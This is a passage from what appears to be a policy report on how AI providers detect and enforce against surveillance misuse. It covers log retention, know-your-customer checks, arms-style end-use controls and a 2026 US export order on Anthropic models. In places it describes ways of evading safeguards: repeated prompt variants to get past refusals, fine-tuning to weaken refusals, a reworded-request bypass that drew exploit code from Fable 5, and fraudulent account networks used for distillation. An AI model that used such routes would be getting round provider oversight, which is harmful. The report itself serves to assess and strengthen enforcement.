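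### How long do providers keep the evidence?

Some violations become clear only when requests are examined together, which requires someone to store them. Anthropic gives the example of a customer who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Each attempt may look like an isolated refusal, but together they show that the customer is trying to get around the refusals.

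Ansari, using documents saved on 22 May 2026, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's cloud keeps them for 90 days as standard and 60 days for designated advanced models. Google shortened the 60 days to 30 in the 30 July version of its addendum. Anthropic's standard period, as described earlier, is also up to 30 days. Ansari describes audit logs for Amazon's Bedrock service but gives no retention period for abuse monitoring.

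Google's 90-day retention covers only prompts that its classifiers have already found suspicious. OpenAI's retention period is shorter, at 30 days, but its documentation says it applies by default to all API use, so investigators can go back to requests that looked innocent when they arrived. Even so, if a customer spends a year building a surveillance platform and the first clear clue appears in the tenth month, most of the unflagged requests from the first nine months will have been deleted.

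Google may scrutinise the cloud customers with the largest contracts the least. By default, it exempts organisations with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which are typically large, from prompt logging for its ordinary models. The exemption makes commercial sense for customers such as banks, which have good reasons to keep their prompts private, but it is also more likely to cover a ministry than a lone programmer. Google has stricter rules for the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models. It logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and a customer can opt out only if the model's provider approves.

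### Zero data retention, private deployment and resale

Zero data retention removes most of the history that investigators need. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for a way to monitor customers without holding their data. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal but not the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's September alternative, described earlier, sends the warnings to the customer instead.

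OpenAI's design is better suited to catching a customer that misuses its own account, provided that the alert contains enough detail to act on. An alert that names only an account and a category of misuse might justify questioning the customer, but hardly a permanent ban.

Providers make exceptions to zero retention for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because it must report them. No comparable law requires it to report a customer who is tracking dissidents.

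If a model runs privately, in an isolated cloud environment that the customer controls, the provider may not receive any requests to classify. The model can still refuse requests, but a customer who can train it further may weaken its refusals. Ansari rated twenty technical methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis, but that none is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the deployment itself. The rating is one author's judgement, partly checked by a second person, but the reasoning seems sound because a provider cannot rely on logs that its adversary controls.

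When a cloud company resells another company's model, evidence of misuse is split between them. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its cloud to share the retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. For Anthropic's older models on Google's cloud, Anthropic may get much less data by default. An investigator at Google might know that a customer is a police supplier but not recognise the pattern in its requests, while an investigator at Anthropic might know the pattern from other cases but never see that customer's requests.

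### What do companies publish about enforcement?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most useful accounts of surveillance cases, which describe what customers asked for and sometimes what the model refused. Google and Microsoft have also published reports on misuse, but these focus more on state-backed hackers. Other companies can learn from such reports what to look for, but the reports rarely show how well enforcement works. Hussain and Vincent note that OpenAI gave little detail on whether content classifiers helped uncover the "Peer Review" case, in which accounts used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests. A classifier that caught these accounts may also catch similar customers, who may still be operating undetected if OpenAI relied on an outside tip.

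Anthropic has also published totals of banned accounts and appeals. A large total is hard to interpret, because a provider might ban a million spammers and miss every intelligence service. To judge enforcement against customers who violate human rights, outsiders would need figures such as:

- the number of surveillance cases that the provider flagged, investigated and confirmed, with API customers counted separately
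- the time between a customer's first serious violation and the ban, and the number of requests that the model answered in between
- the share of API traffic that the provider cannot search for patterns, because of zero data retention, private deployment or resale
- the number of police, military and intelligence customers that applied for approval or an exception, and how many the provider turned down
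- the share of banned customers who came back, and the share of appeals that succeeded

Even these figures would leave out the customers nobody detected. A provider could estimate their number by paying outside testers to open accounts under invented company names and build harmless imitations of surveillance tools, some in one piece and some split into small tasks. If it caught nine out of forty of them, the public would know roughly how much to trust its monitoring. OpenAI would have to arrange such a test itself, because its usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" along with attempts to get around its safeguards. Read literally, the policies would also prohibit much of what Hussain and Vincent did.

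## What can know-your-customer checks reveal about an API customer?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can show a provider who holds an account, who owns the company behind it and whether either has a troubling history. They reveal much less about what the customer will do with the model. Still, a KYC check can stop a customer before the first request, whereas most enforcement of usage policies begins after requests arrive. A KYC check also makes a ban harder to evade, because the banned customer needs a new identity as well as a new account.

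### How banks check a customer

Suppose a company called Delta Analytics asks an American bank for an account. The bank collects the company's name, address and tax number and checks them against official records. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Under US rules, this means anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. If Delta belongs to a holding company in Cyprus, the bank has to find the people who own or control the holding company.

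The bank also rates the risk, based on things like Delta's country, its line of business and the payments it expects to receive. If the rating is high, the bank does enhanced due diligence, which might include asking for audited accounts or proof of where the owners' money came from.

The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open. If Delta said that it bills a dozen local shops each month, the bank's software should raise an alert when $900,000 arrives from an unknown foreign company and leaves the same afternoon. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. If there isn't one, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and is not allowed to tell Delta about the report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that 166 national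 units like FinCEN share intelligence through the Egmont Group.

### What the checks cost and achieve in banking

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, and covers much more than know-your-customer checks.

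The benefits are harder to measure. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is a poor return on such spending, though the estimate doesn't count the criminals the checks deter or the convictions that bank records make possible.

Front companies are a persistent weakness of know-your-customer checks. In an experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted secrecy. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification. To address the problem, FinCEN began requiring companies to report their owners to the government in January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States.

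Banking also shows how much compliance depends on penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller amounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. No regulator fines model providers for skipping KYC checks, so providers today are much like American banks in the 1970s, except that they have commercial reasons to keep some customers out.

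### The same steps on an API account

| Step | What a provider could do | What it might find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Check the company's registration and a representative's passport | A false name or an unsupported country | Stolen or borrowed documents |
| Beneficial ownership | Trace parent companies and owners | A surveillance vendor behind a new brand | Owners who hide behind other people |
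| Risk rating | Ask about the customer's sector, clients and planned use | Police or intelligence clients | Depends on honest answers |
| Enhanced due diligence | Ask for contracts; search news reports, sanctions lists and public tenders | A police contract missing from the application | Takes staff time |
| Continuing monitoring | Compare requests with the declared purpose | A "translation" account that matches faces | Zero data retention and resale |
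| Reporting | Alert an authority or other providers | The same customer on several platforms | No authority has this job |

A provider that stores requests could do some know-your-customer checks better than a bank, because it can read what the customer asked the model to do. A bank sees amounts and counterparties and has to guess what a payment was for.

Reporting is much harder to transfer from banking. Banks report suspicions to governments that want to catch money launderers. When a state tracks its critics, its authorities are the wrong recipient, and a report to them could expose the victims or whoever raised the alarm. If Anthropic had reported the Malian consultant to Mali's authorities, it would have been informing the consultant's client. Providers could warn each other instead, but US antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies tell each other about customers, as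 Egan and Heim point out. They want the government to publish guidance, and model providers would probably need the same guidance.

### What providers check now

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a process called Verified Organization for API customers who want its most advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the customer must present a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations may not qualify.

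OpenAI's organisation verification relies heavily on identifying one person. OpenAI says common reasons for failure include a selfie that does not match the ID and information that does not match the organisation. But an employee's passport does not reveal who owns the company or who its clients are. Customers can also skip the check and accept fewer features. *FAQ*, a guide written by users on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the Sora 2 video model among the features that unverified customers cannot use.

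Anthropic checks identity only in certain situations, such as when a user wants to use particular capabilities or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user holds a physical government photo ID up to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, but does not keep copies.

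According to Anthropic's September threat report, signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, can also trigger a check. Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. This approach spares most customers the check, but a customer who gives no sign of trouble may never have to show a document.

Anthropic also bars any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or through intermediaries, by companies from unsupported regions, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from places such as China were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, and that their home governments could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names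 ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

This is a beneficial ownership test with a higher threshold than the 25% in US banking. It excludes a Singaporean accounting software firm that is 60% owned by a Shenzhen company, but it does not exclude a Singaporean firm that sells face recognition to police and has a 45% Chinese stake. The rule concerns which governments can put pressure on a customer, so it does not exclude a surveillance company whose owners live in a supported country.

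Providers vet customers most thoroughly for capabilities that could do great damage if misused. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give selected organisations stronger models for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic expects to need something similar in biology, where it wants evidence about a user's institution as well as filters on the content. This kind of vetting is hard to apply to surveillance, because building a tool to track protesters takes mostly ordinary programming and data analysis, which every customer expects to be able to do.

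*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they do not qualify. Security researchers have also complained that they do not understand what kind of access they have. A human rights organisation that wants to test a model for misuse might face the same uncertainty.

### Proposals for the cloud

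The best-developed proposals for KYC in AI concern cloud companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim want the US government to require these companies to identify any customer who rents roughly as much computing power as it takes to train a leading model. They would start with the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the directors' names, and the beneficial owners' nationalities and home addresses. It would also ask in general terms what the customer plans to do, and report high-risk customers to the government.

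Few companies would reach this threshold, and most that did would already have the documents because their banks also ask for them. But the proposal aims to identify who trains powerful models, and it does not cover the computing power used to run them. A police contractor who spends $2,000 a month on API requests would fall far below the threshold.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on 29 January 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule would also have applied to foreign resellers.

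The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule probably would not have covered an ordinary model API. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the rule's definition, which requires that the customer be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Someone who rents a server can do that, but someone who sends text to Claude uses software that Anthropic has already chosen. The definition might apply to extra services that let customers run their own code on a provider's machines.

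Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected the Commerce Department to finalize its know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies by the end of that year. It did not, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). A year later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify customers. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips used over the internet, but the Senate had not voted on it. In November 2026 the US export control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to chips, but it does not create a general KYC duty for model APIs.

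*Closing the Remote Access Loop* also gives an example of what enhanced due diligence might find. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. Such records might also name a police contractor.

### Why checking everyone produces mostly false alarms

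False alarms are as much a problem for KYC checks as for the automated classifiers described earlier, but a provider can reduce them by choosing whom to check. In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to customers who use the model to violate people's rights. A check catches 80% of these abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The provider can apply it to every account, or only to 5,000 high-risk accounts that include 100 of the abusers.

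| | Every account | High-risk accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Abusers among them | 200 | 100 |
| Abusers flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,998 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.6% | 62% |
| Abusers not flagged, out of all 200 | 40 | 120 |

A check that is nearly useless across all accounts becomes quite useful when limited to the high-risk group, because abusers make up 2% of that group but only 0.02% of all accounts. If each flag takes four hours to investigate, checking all accounts would create a year's work for about 24 people, while one person could investigate the flags from the high-risk group in under four months. For half of the flags to be correct across all accounts, the check could wrongly flag only about one honest customer in 6,250.

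However, the narrower check finds only 80 of the 200 abusers, instead of 160, because nobody looks at the 100 who are outside the high-risk group. It would find even fewer if abusers learned what puts an account in that group. If half of the 100 abusers in the group left their police clients off the application and ended up among the ordinary accounts, the check would find 40 abusers and still flag about 50 honest customers.

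Customers who know what triggers a closer check can try to avoid it, as bank customers do when they split deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. The usual remedy is to use some signs of risk that the customer does not control, such as ownership records, news reports and the API requests. A provider can also run simple automatic checks on every account and reserve more intensive ones for high-risk accounts.

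### Fake accounts, stolen keys and resale

The best evidence of how customers evade identity checks comes from reports of model copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's replies. The technique is normal, but providers forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says they used commercial proxy services, which resell access to people whom Anthropic does not serve. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

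By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and when Anthropic banned the group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another one. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts and Zhipu used 273. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

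A rule like OpenAI's would make these networks much more expensive to run, because verifying 5,000 organisations within 90 days would require 5,000 different IDs. It would do far less against someone who needs only one account, like the Malian consultant.

KYC checks don't catch someone using a stolen API key, because the provider has checked only the key's owner. In one case in the September report, criminals took an API key from a company's software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. No document check at sign-up could have prevented this, but a sudden change in the account's activity might have revealed it.

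Front companies pose a different problem because their documents can be genuine. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that had no obvious links to it and resold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the exchanges for training. An identity check would have confirmed that the shell company was a registered business, but tracing it to MiniMax would have required an ownership check and records that named the true owner.

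Resale can also bring in surveillance customers who do not know which model they are using. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of a single person in Chengdu and judge whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case management system for a city's police, including a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

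Neither user had tried to deceive Anthropic. Anthropic could have verified all its direct customers and still not have known about either user unless it also knew whom those customers served. Know-your-customer checks could have stopped the fake accounts, though, which would have ended the police engineers' access as well as the copying.

Buyers on the resale market can't be sure which model they are getting either. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resellers supply the model they advertise. The method asks obscure factual questions at the edge of the real model's knowledge, where that model tends to repeat the same answers, including the same mistakes, and other models answer differently. Of 28 reseller connections on six platforms, seven did not match the advertised model. So if lawyers for a detained protester find that a police tool runs on "Claude" from an unofficial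 reseller, they cannot assume that Anthropic's model produced the result. A provider could use the same kind of test to identify which unofficial sellers actually supply its models.

### When the identity is genuine and the purpose is not

A state agency that is not under sanctions, like the interior ministry in the earlier example, can pass every identity check, and so can a contractor with one police client and forty ordinary ones.

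BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that some people want AI companies to ask customers about their purpose as well as their identity, as banks do. Egan and Heim concede that cloud companies can find it difficult to verify a customer's stated plans, because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the seller to see the customer's data. A model provider that stores requests can at least notice when a customer who said they would translate tourist brochures starts sorting people by religion.

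Asking customers what they will use the API for is useful even if some of them lie. The provider can close an account over a false answer, and can look more closely at a customer who truthfully answers something like "social media analysis for the interior ministry".

### People who cannot safely identify themselves

Identity checks can exclude or endanger some of the people human rights due diligence is supposed to protect. An exiled activist may have an expired passport because the government that drove them out refuses to renew it. A refugee may have only a temporary paper document, which Anthropic does not accept. OpenAI's requirement for an ID from a supported country could turn away a Uyghur exile who has only a Chinese passport, but a surveillance contractor with a French passport would meet it. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions.

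Others have the right documents but also have good reasons not to hand them over. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, raises the worry that a verification company might go bankrupt and auction off people's biometric data, or that hackers might steal it. The worry about hackers is reasonable, since the chat service Discord disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

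*Closing the Remote Access Loop* answers the privacy objection to cloud KYC by pointing out that the government would learn who the customers are but not see their content. This answer is weaker for a model API, where the provider may also hold the content. A journalist's requests could include interview notes and the names of sources, and a passport check connects those requests to a real person. Anthropic promises to share identity data with outsiders only when the law requires it, but a journalist investigating a government may fear a lawful order most.

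Providers can avoid most of this harm by checking the API customer but not its end users. A newspaper can verify itself as a company, and its reporters can then use the model without giving the provider their names. Freelancers and small exile groups don't have this protection. A provider could let a university or press freedom organisation vouch for them, although fraudsters would probably try to exploit this too. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

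## Can the end-use checks of the arms trade work for model access?

Arms exporters have long dealt with buyers who are who they claim to be but may still misuse what they buy, and they use end-use checks to address this risk. Some steps in these checks suit model access better than weapons, because a provider can see how a customer uses a model and can stop the service, while a government that has exported a rifle can do neither. But arms control depends on a state that rules on each sale, and no state routinely does this for model access. The United States did so for eighteen days in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to human rights.

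### How a government checks an arms export

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell 2,000 rifles to the national police of another country. It first classifies the rifles by looking for them on the exporting state's control lists. In the United States, the State Department licenses most military equipment, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many states also have a catch-all rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for a specified purpose, such as making chemical weapons.

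The manufacturer then applies for a licence. The application describes the rifles and names everyone who will handle them, including brokers and shipping agents. It usually comes with an end-user certificate, in which the police force states what the rifles are for and promises not to pass them on without the exporting state's consent.

Forgers have repeatedly exploited end-user certificates. In 2002 arms dealers used a false Nigerian certificate to ship about 200 tonnes of Serbian weapons to Liberia, which was then under a UN arms embargo. Licensing officials could probably have exposed the fraud by checking with the Nigerian government.

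Officials next assess the risk, including how the police force is likely to use the rifles. They can grant the licence, attach conditions (such as delivery in stages) or refuse. A refusal stops the sale before the buyer can hurt anyone with the rifles, although the buyer may find another seller. After delivery, officials may visit the armoury and compare the serial numbers with the shipping list.

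### The human rights tests

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets the human rights test for more than 110 states. The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not join. Article 6 forbids an export that would breach a UN arms embargo or the exporting state's other treaty obligations. It also forbids an export if the state knows, when it authorises it, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

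States rarely have that kind of knowledge, so most decisions fall under Article 7. The exporting state must assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights law or the laws of war. It then considers measures that might reduce the risk, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", and states disagree about how great the risk must be. If the police in the example shot at demonstrators last year, one government might refuse to export the rifles and another might approve the sale in return for a promise of better training.

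The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, so it does not apply to a model API. But a provider could ask any government customer the questions in Article 7 almost unchanged. The article also encourages states to reassess a licence when they learn something new. A provider could make better use of this provision because it can still refuse the customer's next request, whereas a state may already have delivered the weapons.

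The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports is much closer to the surveillance cases. It covers "cyber-surveillance items", which are specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under Article 5, an item of this kind that is not on the EU's control list needs an export licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter learns of such a purpose through its own due diligence, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

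Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, the mere possibility of misuse does not make an exporter "aware". But the exporter must take steps to find out, so it can't escape the duty by not asking.

A general-purpose model is not specially designed for covert surveillance, so selling access to one would not normally trigger Article 5. Lakana 360, the Malian interception platform, would almost certainly meet the definition if a company exported it from the EU. The case is harder if a French provider's model writes the central components of such a platform for a customer in Mali. The regulation counts sending software out of the EU electronically as an export, so a regulator could plausibly treat the provider as the exporter. The provider would reply that the customer designed the platform and that no single component was a surveillance item. Article 5 does not settle this,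 because legislators wrote it for companies that know what product they are selling.

### What checks after delivery have found

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme typically makes a few hundred checks a year, compared with tens of thousands of licences. In many years about a fifth or more of the checks have ended unfavourably, for instance because the named buyer had never ordered the goods or could not account for them. Officials choose suspicious deals to check, so this rate can't be generalised to all arms exports.

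Inspectors can miss even the most sensitive equipment. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that officials were behind on required inventories for about $1.0 billion of the shoulder-fired missiles, night-vision devices and other sensitive equipment that the United States had sent to Ukraine, or 59% of its total value. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted the equipment, and inventories are hard to carry out in a war zone. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the military could not fully account for about 110,000 rifles and 80,000 pistols meant for Iraqi forces.

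Inspectors also need the cooperation of the country they are visiting. In February 2022 BIS placed 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List because it could not check them. Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can add the company to that list. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the much stricter Entity List, and its suppliers then generally need a licence.

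A more basic weakness is that most checks establish where a weapon is but not how its owner has used it, so a jet that bombed a market can still pass an inspection of its location and serial number. The GAO reviewed American military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen, where reports had blamed the two countries' attacks for extensive harm to civilians. It concluded in 2022 that the State Department could not show it had investigated any incident of possible misuse of American equipment.

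R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls cannot work for a hosted model because there is no stock to count, no storage facility to assess and no site to visit. Those inspection methods do not work for a hosted model, but a provider that stores requests has better evidence of use than a serial number would give. If the police contractor in the earlier example had sent posts by protest organisers to the model, the stored requests would show that use directly. R Street's stronger argument is that a permitted user can pass the model's replies to someone else. The provider cannot track the replies after that, just as an arms inspector cannot track a stolen rifle.

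### The State Department's guidance of 2020

In September 2020 the US State Department published voluntary guidance for companies that sell products or services with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The guidance applies the UN Guiding Principles to these sales, including sales through private companies that work closely with a government. It also covers capabilities the maker did not intend, so it fits general-purpose technology better than the EU regulation.

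A seller should examine what its product can do, the human rights record of the agency that wants it, the laws that govern surveillance in that country, and any reseller or other intermediary. The guidance lists red flags for each of these, including:

- reports that governments have misused a similar product
- an agency with a record of targeting journalists, activists or minorities
- laws that allow surveillance without independent oversight
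- a buyer whose stated purpose is vague or does not fit the product
- an intermediary that may be hiding the real end user

If the risk is too high, the seller should not make the sale. If it does sell, the guidance recommends contract terms that let it cut off a customer, technical limits on the product, a way for people to report misuse, and continued attention after the sale.

The case of the consultant in Mali would have raised several of these flags once Anthropic knew about the client, starting with the security services' record of abuses. The guidance would have been less useful before then, because it depends on the seller being able to identify the government behind a purchase.

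The guidance has never been binding, and exporters can get a licence without showing that they followed it. It remains on the department's archived website, but in 2025 the department dismissed many employees of the human rights bureau that had worked on such issues. In July 2024, BIS proposed stronger rules that would require licences for a wider range of exports to police and security services in certain countries, and for some facial recognition systems suited to mass surveillance. It had not finalised them when the Biden administration left office.

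### The June 2026 order on Claude

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

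After the government learned of this, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to block chip sales to particular buyers, but never so broadly.

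Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes an export control expert as saying the department had never used this power before. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk does not obviously justify excluding a Canadian lawyer, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

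Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its sign-up process did not ask for nationality, and an internet address shows at best where a user is. Anthropic could not have checked the passports of hundreds of millions of people in one evening. For API customers, verifying the account holder would not have been enough, since an American company may have foreign employees and end users. One such customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

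The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all could produce the same exploit code. If these tests are right, the order did little to limit attackers. It did not affect Anthropic's older models, so a surveillance contractor abroad could have continued its work with one of those.

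On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. The government did not publish the list, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), so the public couldn't tell whether it included a police force or an intelligence agency, or what any of the partners intended to do with the model.

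Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. None of the published commitments mentions human rights. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

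### Is a model's reply an export?

The government withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, which left the main legal question open. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the law might treat as the export when a foreigner uses a hosted model: the model's weights, use of the running model, and its replies.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Weights fit export law best because handing them over transfers the technology itself. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the entry in November 2026. An API customer never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect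 a provider's foreign employees.

It is less clear whether using a running model counts as an export. US law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its source code. It adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export as long as they received no software or controlled technology. The House of Representatives voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

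The best argument on the other side is that access begins to look like a transfer of the technology if distillation, or training a rival model on a model's replies, can reproduce much of the original's ability. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the present rules, but it doesn't show that Congress would be wrong to change them.

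The model's replies are the most interesting candidate for human rights purposes. US rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a reply does reach the user. US control lists already include equipment and software primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. If a model writes such software for a customer abroad, a lawyer could argue that the provider has exported a controlled item without a licence. This approach would target the harmful output without affecting the clinic or the translator. But split-up requests are a problem here too, because a database query or a login page is not a controlled item on its own.

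Lutnick's letter named the two models and required a licence for them as a whole, without relying on particular replies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that what crosses the border in these cases is access to a capability, not possession of a technology, and doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities. He also expects controls on use to turn providers into gatekeepers who have to monitor customers and judge their intentions. Providers already do some of this under their usage policies, so the law would mostly change who decides what they look for.

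### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS returned to remote access with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to supply such chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran.

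Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. A change of use after delivery also counts, and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

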